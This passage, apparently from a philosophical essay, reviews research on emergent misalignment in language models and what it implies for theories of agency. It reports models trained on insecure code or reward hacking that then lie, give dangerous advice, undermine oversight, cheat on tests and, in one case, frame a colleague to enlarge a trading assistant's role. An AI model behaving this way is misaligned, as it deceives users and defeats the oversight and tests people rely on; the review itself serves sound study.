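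The fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They scored 47.4% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, below the original model. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code, and the other from the same insecure code, but in examples where the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Since the second control learned from the same flawed code as the misaligned model, the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request mattered because it gave the assistant a reason to write insecure code without malicious intent.

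Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, got a similar result with a single sentence. They kept the users' requests and the insecure code, and put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. When they tested the model without that sentence, it gave far fewer misaligned answers than a model trained on the unmodified examples. A sentence that mentioned code but not the errors in it did not have this effect.

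Their explanation is easier to see in a harmless case. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later replied in English, often still in capitals. The instruction had already made the Spanish unsurprising, so training did less to make the model speak Spanish in general. In the same way, an instruction to be evil makes the insecure code unsurprising, so training does less to make the model evil in general.

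Tan and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with training examples in which nobody does anything wrong. In these examples, the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Examples with popular tastes did not have this effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent in the odd answers. If so, it distinguishes good from bad only crudely, since most people don't consider strange taste in music immoral.

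### How robust the effect is

Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect in many other conditions, including in models with no safety training and in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. So it doesn't depend on one dataset or one method. Its size is less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single rate of misaligned answers depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can count a loss of ability as a change in conduct.

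Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on good advice, then on risky advice again. About forty examples of good advice seemed to undo the misalignment from the first round and prevent it from returning in the third. But the good answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the final round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that the effect is brittle and depends on surface features of the data.

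Training on the control examples with the legitimate request can also lead to misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on those examples and then asked it ordinary questions, with a note saying that the user was preparing materials for a class. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, and almost never without the note. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers, with or without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

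The same thing happened when they mixed good examples in with the bad ones. GPT-4o models trained on examples that were 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but the rate was 25% when the instructions asked for answers formatted like Python code. So including a legitimate request or many good examples in the training may keep bad conduct from spreading everywhere, but a cue can still trigger it.

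### Telling a model that cheating is acceptable

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. This fault can arise without anyone choosing bad examples. For instance, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might make the program exit before the tests run. The team trained models on coding tasks that allowed such cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report that the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and undermine oversight. When the training instructions said that the hack was acceptable, the models still cheated but did not develop the broader misbehaviour.

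Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking in four openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They got the models to cheat reliably, but the misbehaviour was patchy. In one test, where a trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague, one version of the smallest model did so 65% of the time. The largest model, in a different version of the experiment, learned to cheat but otherwise hardly changed. They couldn't confirm that calling the hack acceptable helped, but a reply in the discussion of their post agrees that low rates and wide error bars make it hard to say much about this.

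Jose and Stastny gave a model coding problems with incorrect tests, so it had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on a range of evaluations. When the instructions described the hack as aligned behaviour, the models cheated just as much, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never cheated.

Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model the same opinion before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents, such as magazine articles, which presented reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The training seemed to work when they questioned the model, which spoke well of reward hacking, held to this view when challenged and approved of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, these models were more misaligned than models that had received neither the documents nor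 the reassuring instructions. Their runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents had already made the model slightly more misaligned before it cheated, but too little to account for the whole difference. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were meant to break.

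### What this suggests about evaluation

These experiments don't refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about how goals relate to intelligence, not to evaluation. But they do count against the view that engineers could change one thing a language model pursues and leave everything else as it was. The model's later behaviour depended on how the training examples characterised its conduct. Training on the same lines of code led it to help a teacher in one setting and to praise Nazis in another. Anyone who tried to give such a model only a love of paperclips might find that much else changed too, as happened with the recorder solos.

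This gives some support to defenders of the guise-of-the-good thesis, who hold that we can't separate what an agent pursues from how the agent sees it. But it doesn't support the hope that this connection will make machines good. If these models do register their conduct as bad, they still take up more conduct of the same kind. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that earlier research found a correlation between how harmfully such models behave and how they assess themselves, which gives little reason to think that recognizing harm prevents it.

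It is also unclear whether more capable models do better. In an interview that Qureshi summarises for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, who worked with Betley and Dubiński, holds that stronger models are more vulnerable to emergent misalignment than weaker ones. The result for Golechha and colleagues' largest model suggests the opposite, though OpenAI had already given that model its full training, which may have protected it. The correction argument needs a trend towards better goals, which nobody has shown so far.

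A model that frames a colleague to enlarge its own role has a recognisable motive, if it has a motive at all. Such behaviour therefore does not establish that these models want what is bad because it is bad, as Milton's Satan claims to.

The model that praised reward hacking raises a more awkward question for the content version of the thesis, on which an agent acts because of what it believes to be good. If the model's stated approval had expressed its evaluation, and that evaluation had shaped what it learned, learning to cheat should have been as harmless for it as for the models given reassuring instructions. So either its statements didn't express its evaluation, or its evaluation didn't shape what it learned. A defender of the attitude version could welcome the first possibility, but the model may also have had no evaluation to express.

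### Characters from human writing

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an explanation that needs no evaluation of that kind. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which requires predicting what many sorts of people and fictional characters would do. Further training then picks out and refines one character, the assistant that users talk to. Each new example is evidence about what this character is like. Somebody who slips flaws into other people's programs is probably malicious, and malicious people in books and on the internet also say other malicious things, whereas somebody who writes flawed code for a teacher is only being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to how a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

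There is some evidence for this inside the models. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strengthened with emergent misalignment. According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, and adjusting it can increase or reduce the misbehaviour.

On this reading, a model needs to know which kinds of conduct go together in human writing, but it need not regard any of them as good or bad, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting anyone dead. The experiments would then be better evidence about human writing than about agency. Human writers mostly give villains motives that readers can understand, such as power or revenge, so a model that imitates villains will seem to pursue things it sees as good in some way, whether or not the thesis is true.

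When someone started the private reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the goal of the hypothetical paperclip maximiser. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had given the model that goal, and think it was drawing on familiar stories about AI. The completion is therefore not evidence that an agent can want paperclips for their own sake.

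Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their account covers. Systems that learned chess or Go by reinforcement alone had no human characters to draw on, and presumably neither did Dung's circling systems. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, language models might acquire goals that belong to no character. The link between what a system pursues and how people would judge it may hold only for systems that learned most of what they know from people.

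Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that even explaining emergent misalignment in terms of characters goes too far. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of several hundred questions lay from the bad examples in a model's internal representations. The further a question was from those examples, the less evil the answer after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such trend. Rewriting the examples from advice to code, or from code to advice, while keeping their content the same cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also predict from a model's activity before fine-tuning how well aligned its answers would be.

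This fits Dubiński's finding that misconduct returns when a question resembles the training examples. It may also explain part of the effect of a legitimate request, which could move the examples further from ordinary questions. But distance explains where misconduct spreads better than why it arises, which also depended on what the examples meant. Secure code is about as close to ordinary questions as insecure code is, yet training on it did no harm. Tan and colleagues' sentence about code had nearly the same wording as the one that worked, but it failed because it did not mention the errors.

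To show that a model evaluates its conduct, and doesn't merely sort it as human writers would, researchers would need a case in which the model's evaluation differs from the writers' sorting. Jose and Stastny's documents nearly provided such a case. They gave a model a favourable opinion of something that its earlier training data linked with misconduct, but when the model learned to cheat, the older link seems to have had more influence than the new opinion.
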